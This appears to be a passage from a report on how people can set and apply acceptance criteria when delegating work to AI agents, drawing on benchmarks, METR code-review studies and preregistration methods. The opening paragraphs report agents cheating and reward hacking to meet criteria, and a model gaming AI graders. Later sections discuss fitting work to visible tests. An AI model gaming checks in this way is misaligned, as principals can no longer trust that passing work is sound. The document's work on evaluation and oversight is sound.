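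An agent can also meet criteria by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how models in training can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward, known as reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, tracks how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Fakti.bg news report on the tracker, gives rates for December 2026, averaged over 25 scenarios, that ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

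These rates depend on the test as well as the model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs on the tracker and 11 per cent on another benchmark, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the next most honest model on CheatBench reached 39 per cent. A principal cannot learn from either benchmark how often an agent will cheat on their own tasks.

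A model that rarely cheats may still pursue the wrong goal. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it concerns the model with the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

### Which criteria to show the agent

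Suppose ten qualities matter in a report and the written criteria cover only four. A careful agent gets nine right, and a careless agent gets five. If neither can see the criteria and their faults fall at random, the careful agent meets all four 60 per cent of the time and the careless one about 2 per cent, so a pass is strong evidence of care. If both see the criteria and attend to those four qualities first, both always pass, and the principal learns nothing about the other six. But hiding the criteria is wasteful, because the principal then rejects 40 per cent of the careful agent's reports, each for a single fault that a sentence of instruction could have prevented.

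Showing the agent every criterion gives it fair notice and wastes the least work. It does little harm when the criterion covers everything the principal wants. If a report has to fit on two pages of a newsletter, it doesn't matter that the agent was aiming for two pages.

Withholding every criterion wastes the most work, and it is fair only when any competent professional would meet the criteria without being told. A tax adviser should mention a deadline if missing it could cost the client a tax break, so Anna could reasonably withhold that criterion. Telling the agent to look for a deadline would also give away much of the answer.

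As a compromise, the principal can show the agent all the requirements but only some of the cases that test them. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, makes ten projects public and uses the other 230 for scoring. In the complaints example, the principal could show the agent 20 of the 40 labels, to teach it how the principal sorts complaints, and keep 20 for the check. If the agent matches all 20 visible labels but only 16 of the hidden ones, it has probably copied the visible ones or fitted its work too closely to them. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time would match 16 or fewer of the hidden 20 only about 2 times in 100. Holding back only 20 labels makes the check less precise. For an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 labels and 6 with 40.

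Hidden cases also become less useful once the agent gets feedback on them. If the principal returns the report with a list of mismatched complaints, the agent can use those answers on its next attempt. Test names and results alone were enough to help the agents in *Building to the Test*. A principal who expects several rounds should therefore hold back some labels for the last one.

### Code that passes its tests

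METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether AI work passes tests with whether it is acceptable. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source software projects. Its code passed hidden tests, written by the developers who originally did the tasks, in 38 per cent of runs. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project without changes.

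Four of those 15 solutions had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original tasks took. The agent never saw the tests, so these failures cannot have come from tailoring its code to pass them.

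The sample was small, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used real maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four of them reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of these changes had poor style, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

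The tests seldom rejected valid work. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. In Lahiri's terms, the tests were nearly sound but far from complete.

These results weaken the fourth premise less than they might seem to. Formatting, documentation and test coverage are easy to write down as criteria, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have surpassed. The studies mainly show that the tests covered only part of what maintainers wanted. A principal who accepts code because it passes a few tests is also checking only part of what they want, but could fix much of this by writing a longer list of criteria.

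### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

A set of tests can also fail to show which of two agents is better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. On the work tasks, which were graded by hand, Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

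*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests some reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. A principal risks both problems by writing criteria only for what is easy to count and then showing them to the agent.

The 17-point gap suggests that it matters who writes the criteria and who applies them. It does not measure the advantage of judgment over criteria, because Epoch's graders also used a written rubric. The tasks come from a single research organisation, so the gap could be different elsewhere.

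### Nobody compared the claim with the number

A criterion helps only if somebody checks the work against it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed how 20 professionals at a large technology company checked, or failed to check, an agent's work. The group had five data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers each. Each participant had 30 minutes and the same coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had used this task in hiring.

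The data did not record who had left, as the written brief stated, so participants had to construct a stand-in for leaving. In a trial run, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This is like declaring that everyone with few meetings has left, and then "predicting" departures from the number of meetings. The resulting model's accuracy of 90 per cent or more was therefore meaningless, but a principal who had written "at least 90 per cent accurate" in advance would have accepted it.

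Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of those models had this circular flaw. None of the 11 people noticed, although four of them counted as experts on the study's measure. Nine of the 20 participants reviewed the agent's work only on the surface. Ma and colleagues scored completeness (whether the four required parts were there) separately from validity (whether the method made sense):

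| How participants reviewed the work | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface review | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asking the agent questions | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Critical guidance | 4 | 16% | 62% |

One designer sent the agent only two prompts. The first contained the whole brief, and the second asked whether the result included all the required outputs. It did, and the designer received full marks for completeness. But checking for the required outputs did not reveal that the model was circular or that the designer could not explain how it worked.

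Participants then reviewed, without AI, another analysis that contained planted errors. Of the participants, 70 per cent noticed that it wrongly excluded people who had not adopted a certain tool. Nobody noticed another error, which required comparing a claim with its evidence. The analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship, but the text beside them explained what a negative relationship would mean.

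People who trusted AI more before the task were more confident in the result afterwards, but their work was no better. Ma and colleagues treat all their findings as hypotheses because the sample was small and came from one company, and time was limited. Nobody in the study wrote acceptance criteria first, so we can't tell from it whether that would have helped. The findings do suggest wording criteria as actions. A reviewer could tick off "the conclusions are supported" after another surface review, but would have to look up the −0.005 to meet "beside each conclusion, write the figure that supports it".

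Having another AI system do the check doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers used a language model to draft their scores, and two experts had to correct 15 of the 160. Most corrections concerned the validity of the model, where the AI grader sometimes missed the circularity even though the rubric covered it. AI judges did much worse on the Remote Labor Index. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that they ranked the AI models correctly but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. Judging a building design, for instance, can require opening the 3D model in professional software, which current agents do badly.

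### Rejecting good work over trifles

Lists of criteria can also be too strict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that judges whether an agent has completed a web task, such as buying a product or booking a table. The program's early rubrics, written by a language model, often contained requirements the user had never stated. Suppose a task has four real requirements and the rubric adds two invented ones. An agent that meets only the four real ones has done everything the user wanted, but it scores 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent, and fails if the pass mark is 80 per cent.

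Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem, because they can penalize one mistake several times. If the complaints report merges late and lost parcels into one cause, it could lose points for the list of causes, the counts, and their order. A rubric for the request "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic" would penalize every correct purchase if it had a separate criterion for each kind. Rosset and colleagues mark such criteria as conditional and drop whichever does not apply.

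They also had to decide which departures matter. They assume that most users would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, or for booking through a different website if they mainly wanted the table. A criterion that demanded the exact price would reject the rounded one, which might be right for an accountant, so the principal has to know what the figure is for.

If an output must meet every criterion, a longer list makes it more likely to fail over something trivial. An output with a 97 per cent chance of meeting each of 100 independent criteria has only about a 5 per cent chance of meeting them all. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria but met all of them on just 3 per cent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Many of those failures probably weren't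 trivial, since stronger models tended to miss details scattered across several files. Still, a person delegating work with a long list should mark which criteria are essential.

### Criteria drafted by the AI

An agent can write a long list of criteria in seconds. This report has no direct measurement of how good such lists are for everyday delegation, but Rosset and colleagues compared a human expert with an automated research agent at designing the whole judging program. The agent reached about 70 per cent of the expert's quality in 5 per cent of the time, roughly a day instead of three weeks. It made cautious changes and missed the larger ideas that had helped most. However, when the agent started from the expert's best version, it improved that version.

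A model given only the request will tend to suggest criteria that suit almost any task of that kind. For the complaints report, it might propose a clear summary and a professional tone, but it could not derive the two-page limit, which depends on who will read the report. Generic criteria are also easy to approve without thinking, and each one could later be a reason to reject good work.

When the model that does the work also writes the criteria, the larger loss is independence, because the criteria can contain the same misreadings as the work. Tests can have the same problem when one AI writes both the tests and the code, though TiCoder's users kept some control by approving each test first. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The problem gets worse when the model has seen the output before writing the criteria, as it had for the later criteria in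 Szymanski and colleagues' study. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that wrote and scored a rubric in one step tailored it to what the agent had done, so they now generate the rubric from the task alone.

A principal can easily maintain the same separation. They can write down the few criteria they care about most, ask a different model that has not seen the output what is missing, and then delete any criterion they would not reject a report for failing.

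### An expert's verdict beside the list

No list covers everything that can go wrong. An agent might buy the right product and add a warranty that nobody asked for. Rosset and colleagues argue that rubrics cannot anticipate such side effects, so their program searches the whole record for them separately. Some criteria also rely on knowledge they don't state. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines investment banking rubrics of 67 to 128 criteria each, and even these assume that the judge knows the accounting conventions. These gaps are a reason to ask an expert whether they would accept the work as a whole, as well as checking the list. A tax adviser who read the answer to Anna would probably have noticed the missing deadline.

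But an overall verdict is also open to the biases that affected supervisors when they graded Sam. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators let well-written errors pass as the tasks became denser. Experts can be inconsistent too. When METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 per cent. Standards may have changed since the original decisions, but some of the disagreement must be noise.

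Narrow criteria seem to produce more consistent judgments. Two bankers independently applied 2,464 of them for Dücker and colleagues and agreed on 92 per cent. At that rate they would still disagree on about eight criteria in a typical task, but they would know which ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with the percentage for whole changes, because a whole change can fail for many reasons while each criterion covers one.

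An expert's verdict can have some of this precision if the expert has to name, for each rejection, a defect that someone else can check. METR asked its maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection. Another programmer can test the claim that a change breaks other code, but has little way to check the claim that it feels wrong. The principal can also let the expert reject work that meets the list but not excuse work that fails it, so a report with 33 matches still fails even if it contains an interesting discovery. A principal who dislikes a sound report's conclusion could still go looking for defects, so the expert should be someone with no stake in that conclusion.

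## Changing criteria after seeing the work without losing the safeguard

An expert who rejects work for a fault that nobody listed is adding a criterion after seeing the output. People who delegate work to AI often have good reason to do the same. They can set the criteria first and then change them openly, so that anyone can see the original standard, the new one and how the output did on each. This is a middle course between never changing the criteria and writing them only after seeing the output.

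### Dated amendments

An amendment records the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. This guards against silent revision, including when the principal forgets that "at least 33" used to be 36. By default, people keep poor records of such changes. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide for psychologists, reports that researchers leave most departures from their preregistered plans unreported or report them unsystematically. Claesen and colleagues found it hard to tell what researchers had planned even after reading the plans.

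An amendment's date doesn't show what the principal knew when writing it. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes an imaginary researcher, Reggie, who recruits extra participants and removes some data before analysing the rest. He discloses both changes, but readers have only his word that he made them before he knew the results. The paper proposes registering dated updates as the study proceeds.

A principal can do something similar by opening the agent's work in stages, such as the labels before the conclusions, and dating any amendment before opening the next stage. Others still have to trust that the principal didn't read ahead.

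### Two verdicts

The principal can also give two verdicts, one on the criteria as written and one all things considered, so that an override doesn't look like a pass. Researchers have a close equivalent. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a planned experiment on attitudes to AI in facial surgery, commits to a table giving, for any departure from its plan, the original decision, the change, the reason and the result of the analysis as first planned. The Psych Transparency Guide's *Preregistration* chapter likewise recommends a sensitivity analysis for unexpected departures, which checks whether the result holds under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis.

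The second verdict is as open to bias as any other overall judgment. If it alone decides what happens to the report, the first can become a formality. Requiring a colleague's agreement whenever the two verdicts differ can prevent this.

### When a departure is reasonable

Neither device tells the principal which changes to make. The methodologist Daniël Lakens has worked out an answer for preregistered studies. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, discusses five situations that can call for a departure. Each has a counterpart in the complaints example:

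| Situation | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | Three of the 40 complaints turn out to be spam |
| Error in the plan | The principal typed "36 of 400" instead of "36 of 40" |
| Missing information | The criteria don't settle how to label a complaint with two causes |
| Violation of an untested assumption | The principal assumed that careful people would agree on nearly every label, but they agree on only 34 of 40 |
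| Falsification of an auxiliary hypothesis (a supporting assumption) | The principal relied on customers to identify the cause, but the warehouse never sent many of the "late" parcels |

In *Preregistration and Transparency*, a textbook chapter, Lakens judges departures from a preregistered plan by their effect on severity and validity. Lakens calls a test severe if it is likely to expose a wrong prediction and likely to support a right one. Validity is the approximate truth of the conclusion. A departure can reduce severity and still be worthwhile if it makes the conclusion more valid. It can also increase severity, as when researchers exclude participants who were too drunk to answer properly. Lakens asks researchers to state when, where and why they departed from the plan, then assess the effect on severity and validity.

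For a verdict, severity means how reliably the check fails poor work and passes good work. An agent that labels each complaint correctly with a probability of 80 per cent has an 8 per cent chance of getting at least 36 of 40 matches, but a 44 per cent chance of getting at least 33. Lowering the threshold from 36 to 33 therefore makes the check much less severe, and an interesting discovery about a software update does not make the verdict on the labels more valid. Adding a requirement, such as a breakdown by software release, does not make the check easier to pass, and it makes the verdict more valid if the company needs that breakdown.

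Other changes are harder to assess. In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, Rubin (2025) summarises Lakens's method, in which readers should ask what other defensible analyses the researcher could have chosen and what results those would have given. Suppose four of the seven mismatched complaints seem ambiguous. The principal could count them as errors (33 of 40, or 82.5 per cent), give half credit (35 of 40, or 87.5 per cent) or drop them (33 of 36, or 92 per cent). Only dropping them brings the score to 90 per cent, so whether the work passes would depend on how the principal chose to score them.

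Rubin objects that this accounts only for the data in hand. A researcher might plan one standard test for comparing averages, then switch to another because the groups vary by different amounts. That change is sensible, but other data would have prompted other sensible changes. Nobody knows how many, so nobody can calculate how often the whole procedure would produce a false positive. Rubin concludes that severity is no easier to judge with a plan that allows such departures than with no plan. Lakens holds that, in practice, a preregistered test with a departure is still more severe than a test without preregistration.

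Rubin's objection applies fully to a principal who looks for a reasonable way to amend the criteria each time a report fails. Each amendment may be defensible, but together they give poor work an unknown number of extra chances to pass.

### Learning from trial outputs and judging fresh ones

The objection is much weaker if the amended criteria apply only to new work. Lakens makes a related point that researchers can't test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. If the principal reads about the software update and then requires the report to mention it, that report passes automatically, but a second version or a second agent's report could fail. New data may take scientists months to collect, while an agent can often redo its work in an hour.

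A criterion does not always have to be written before the principal sees the work. Rubin quotes a definition of severity by Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos in which the inference under test is "not necessarily predesignated". If a report assigns one cause to each of 400 complaints but its counts add up to 430, the principal can reject it even if no criterion written beforehand covered the total.

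Principals can also plan to learn from a few trial outputs, settle the criteria, and then judge only new outputs by them. This guards against fitting the standard to the work under review. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people to write criteria for a hospital chatbot while reading 50 of its replies to patients. Participants started with their expectations and revised their criteria as they read. They found poor replies easier to spot than to explain. One objected to the phrase "it sucks" but struggled to say what rule it broke. Comparing good and bad replies helped them form criteria, which is a reason to look at several trial outputs rather than one.

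However, a small trial will often miss rare faults. If one output in five has a certain fault, a trial of five outputs has a 67 per cent chance of including it. If one in twenty has it, the chance is 23 per cent.

### RubricCraft: criteria from differences between solutions

Software can also compare trial outputs to find gaps in the criteria. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a Total column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The criteria require a column labelled Total, correct sums and unmodified other sheets. One agent enters formulas. Another pastes the same totals as fixed numbers, which won't update if somebody corrects a sales figure. A third enters formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet.

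No criterion distinguishes the first two attempts, and the third passes or fails depending on whether the grader counts restyling as a modification. Both gaps are easy to miss until someone compares the attempts. RubricCraft looks for them in four steps:

1. AI agents attempt the task, ideally using different models and settings.
2. A grader checks each attempt against each criterion and cites its evidence.
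3. An analyser looks for criteria that fail good work, are too vague to check or give every attempt the same result. It also looks for important differences that no criterion covers.
4. A fixer revises the criteria, and the cycle repeats until they pass the checks or the rounds run out.

A criterion that every attempt meets isn't necessarily useless. "Don't change the other sheets" may protect something important even if no agent breaks it.

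The team tested the system on 259 spreadsheet tasks, using outputs from three models. Of the 312 outputs that differed substantially from the reference solutions, 29.5 per cent passed the system's criteria, compared with 42.6 per cent for simpler criteria that the same model wrote from the task and the source workbook. None of the 190 outputs that the benchmark's checker accepted failed the system's criteria, while 2.6 per cent failed the simpler ones.

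The main run used one attempt per task, so these gains did not come from comparing solutions. The model that wrote the criteria could see how the reference solution differed from the original workbook. Its first drafts of the criteria did about as well as the revised versions.

A separate run that compared attempts from three model families revised 20 sets of criteria that the single-attempt run had not changed. AI reviewers audited 19 of these revisions and judged 11 better, 4 worse and 4 neutral. They also found the reference solution wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. But the revised criteria passed many more of one model's outputs that conflicted with the references. Some of those outputs were probably right, while some of the revisions were mistakes, such as accepting an error that all three models had made. No people judged the criteria or the outputs.

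The differences are useful to a principal because they raise questions such as "Should the totals update when somebody corrects a sale?" The principal can answer these from the purpose of the spreadsheet, without knowing which agent did what. A single polished output makes its features look like the natural standard. Comparing several outputs should draw out the principal's intentions with less of that risk, because the differences show that each feature was a choice. Hasanbeig and colleagues had software answer the questions, so their results can't confirm this idea. The TiCoder experiment comes closer to testing it, because programmers answered the questions.

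### Approval by someone who can't see which output gains

A principal who has read the outputs may still favour one of them when amending the criteria. A colleague can approve or refuse the change after seeing only the aim, the proposed wording and the reason. The principal could offer several options, such as thresholds of 34, 36 and 38, so that the colleague is less able to guess which one would let a failing report pass.

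The colleague may guess the result anyway, since people seldom ask for a lower threshold after a success. Colleagues also have their own tastes. In the hospital chatbot study, one participant thought expressions of sympathy wasted patients' time, while two others saw them as empathy. The colleague should therefore judge whether the reason for the change follows from the principal's aim. The colleague must also be able to refuse the change, since showing reviewers the registered outcome achieved little in the medical journal trial.

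### Hiding the decisive feature

Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, which hides the answer from the people deciding how to calculate it. Stanford News (2015) describes a proposal by the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter to use the practice more widely. A computer alters the data, for example by adding a secret number to the answer, so that researchers don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis.

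Researchers also commit in advance to publish whatever result appears when they remove the disguise, as UBC's *Blind Analyses* explains. They can still look at the data and correct mistakes, and a blind analysis can still be wrong. According to Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, there is at least circumstantial evidence that experimenters' preconceptions biased past measurements, so blind analysis is partly a precaution.

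Blinding usually needs two people. *Flexible Yet Fair* has one disguise the data and the other settle on an analysis. In delegated work, a colleague or another AI system could withhold the report's conclusions and the agent's closing message until the principal has settled the criteria.

This works only if somebody knows in advance which feature might sway the principal. A conclusion about a software update is easy to hide, but fluent writing is much harder to hide from someone judging the report. If the principal also has to assess the feature itself, they must settle the criteria before seeing it.

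### The complaints report from start to finish

The principal in the complaints example starts with the original four criteria but suspects that the report's conclusions might affect the verdict, so a colleague removes those conclusions before the review.

| Step | Error it blocks |
|---|---|
| With the conclusions and the agent's labels hidden, the principal checks the 40 complaints and decides that all are clear enough to count | Dropping awkward mismatches later |
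| The principal counts 33 matches, learns from the colleague that the full report has four pages, and records "fails as written" | Lowering the bar because of an interesting finding |
| After reading about the software update, the principal drafts a dated amendment asking for a breakdown by software release, but keeps the threshold at 36 and the limit at two pages | Ignoring a real need, or using it to excuse inaccurate labels |
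| The colleague approves the amendment without seeing how any report scored | Tailoring the change to a favoured report |
| The principal's second verdict is to return the report, but to warn the software team about the update at once | Treating an urgent finding as a reason to accept the whole report |
| The principal sends the agent the amended criteria, but not the seven mismatched complaints | Holding the agent to an unstated rule, or letting it correct only the known errors |
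| Before opening the new version, the principal labels 40 complaints drawn at random from the other 360 | Judging the work on cases that shaped the feedback |

The reason for the amendment would have been convincing beforehand, because the company can reverse a software release. Suppose the new version of the report matches 37 of the 40 fresh labels, fits on two pages, has accurate quotes and includes the breakdown. It passes, and the principal records the verdict before anyone acts on it, to avoid outcome bias.

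The whole procedure takes twice as much labelling as a single check, plus a colleague's time. Under the break-even model, it makes sense only when accepting a bad report would do real harm. For a minor task, a dated amendment may be enough.

### How much 37 out of 40 proves

A score of 37 out of 40 is 92.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the agent's true accuracy runs from about 80 to 97 per cent. For the original score of 33, the interval runs from about 68 to 91 per cent. The intervals overlap, and a rise of four matches between two samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

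The threshold of 36 separates very good agents from poor ones, but not from fairly good ones:

| Probability that the agent labels a complaint correctly | Chance of at least 36 matches in 40 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 8% |
| 82.5% | 15% |
| 85% | 26% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 95% |

If the agent only added the breakdown and its accuracy stayed at 82.5 per cent, it would have a 15 per cent chance of passing on the fresh sample. Three attempts, each on a new sample, would raise its chance of passing at least once to about 38 per cent, so the principal should report every round.

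Meeting the threshold also doesn't show that the agent's accuracy is at least 90 per cent. To rule out a lower accuracy at the usual 5 per cent level, the principal would need all 40 labels to match. An agent with exactly 90 per cent accuracy gets at least 39 right about 8 per cent of the time, but all 40 only 1.5 per cent of the time. Labelling 160 complaints would roughly halve the margin of error but take four times the work.

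### Which devices have evidence from AI work

Most of these devices rest on analogy with research. The exception is asking about differences between solutions, although the experiment with TiCoder was small:

| Device | Evidence from people judging AI work | Nearest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dated amendments | None found | Audits of preregistered studies, which found many undisclosed departures |
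| Two verdicts | None found | Sensitivity analysis in research |
| Trial outputs, then fresh ones | Small studies of how criteria change, but not of whether verdicts improve | Separate training and test data in machine learning |
| Questions from differing solutions | TiCoder's experiment with 15 programmers | The AI-graded tests by Hasanbeig and colleagues |
| Approval by someone who can't see which output gains | None found | The journal trial, though its reviewers could see the results |
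| Hiding the decisive feature | None that compares hiding it with showing it | The experiment in which 120 research teams either preregistered or planned on altered data |

METR hid from all the maintainers in its study whether a person or an AI had written each change, so the study can't show what difference the hiding made. The case for fresh samples depends less on such experiments, because an agent can't pass a new random sample just by correcting the old one, whatever the principal's biases.
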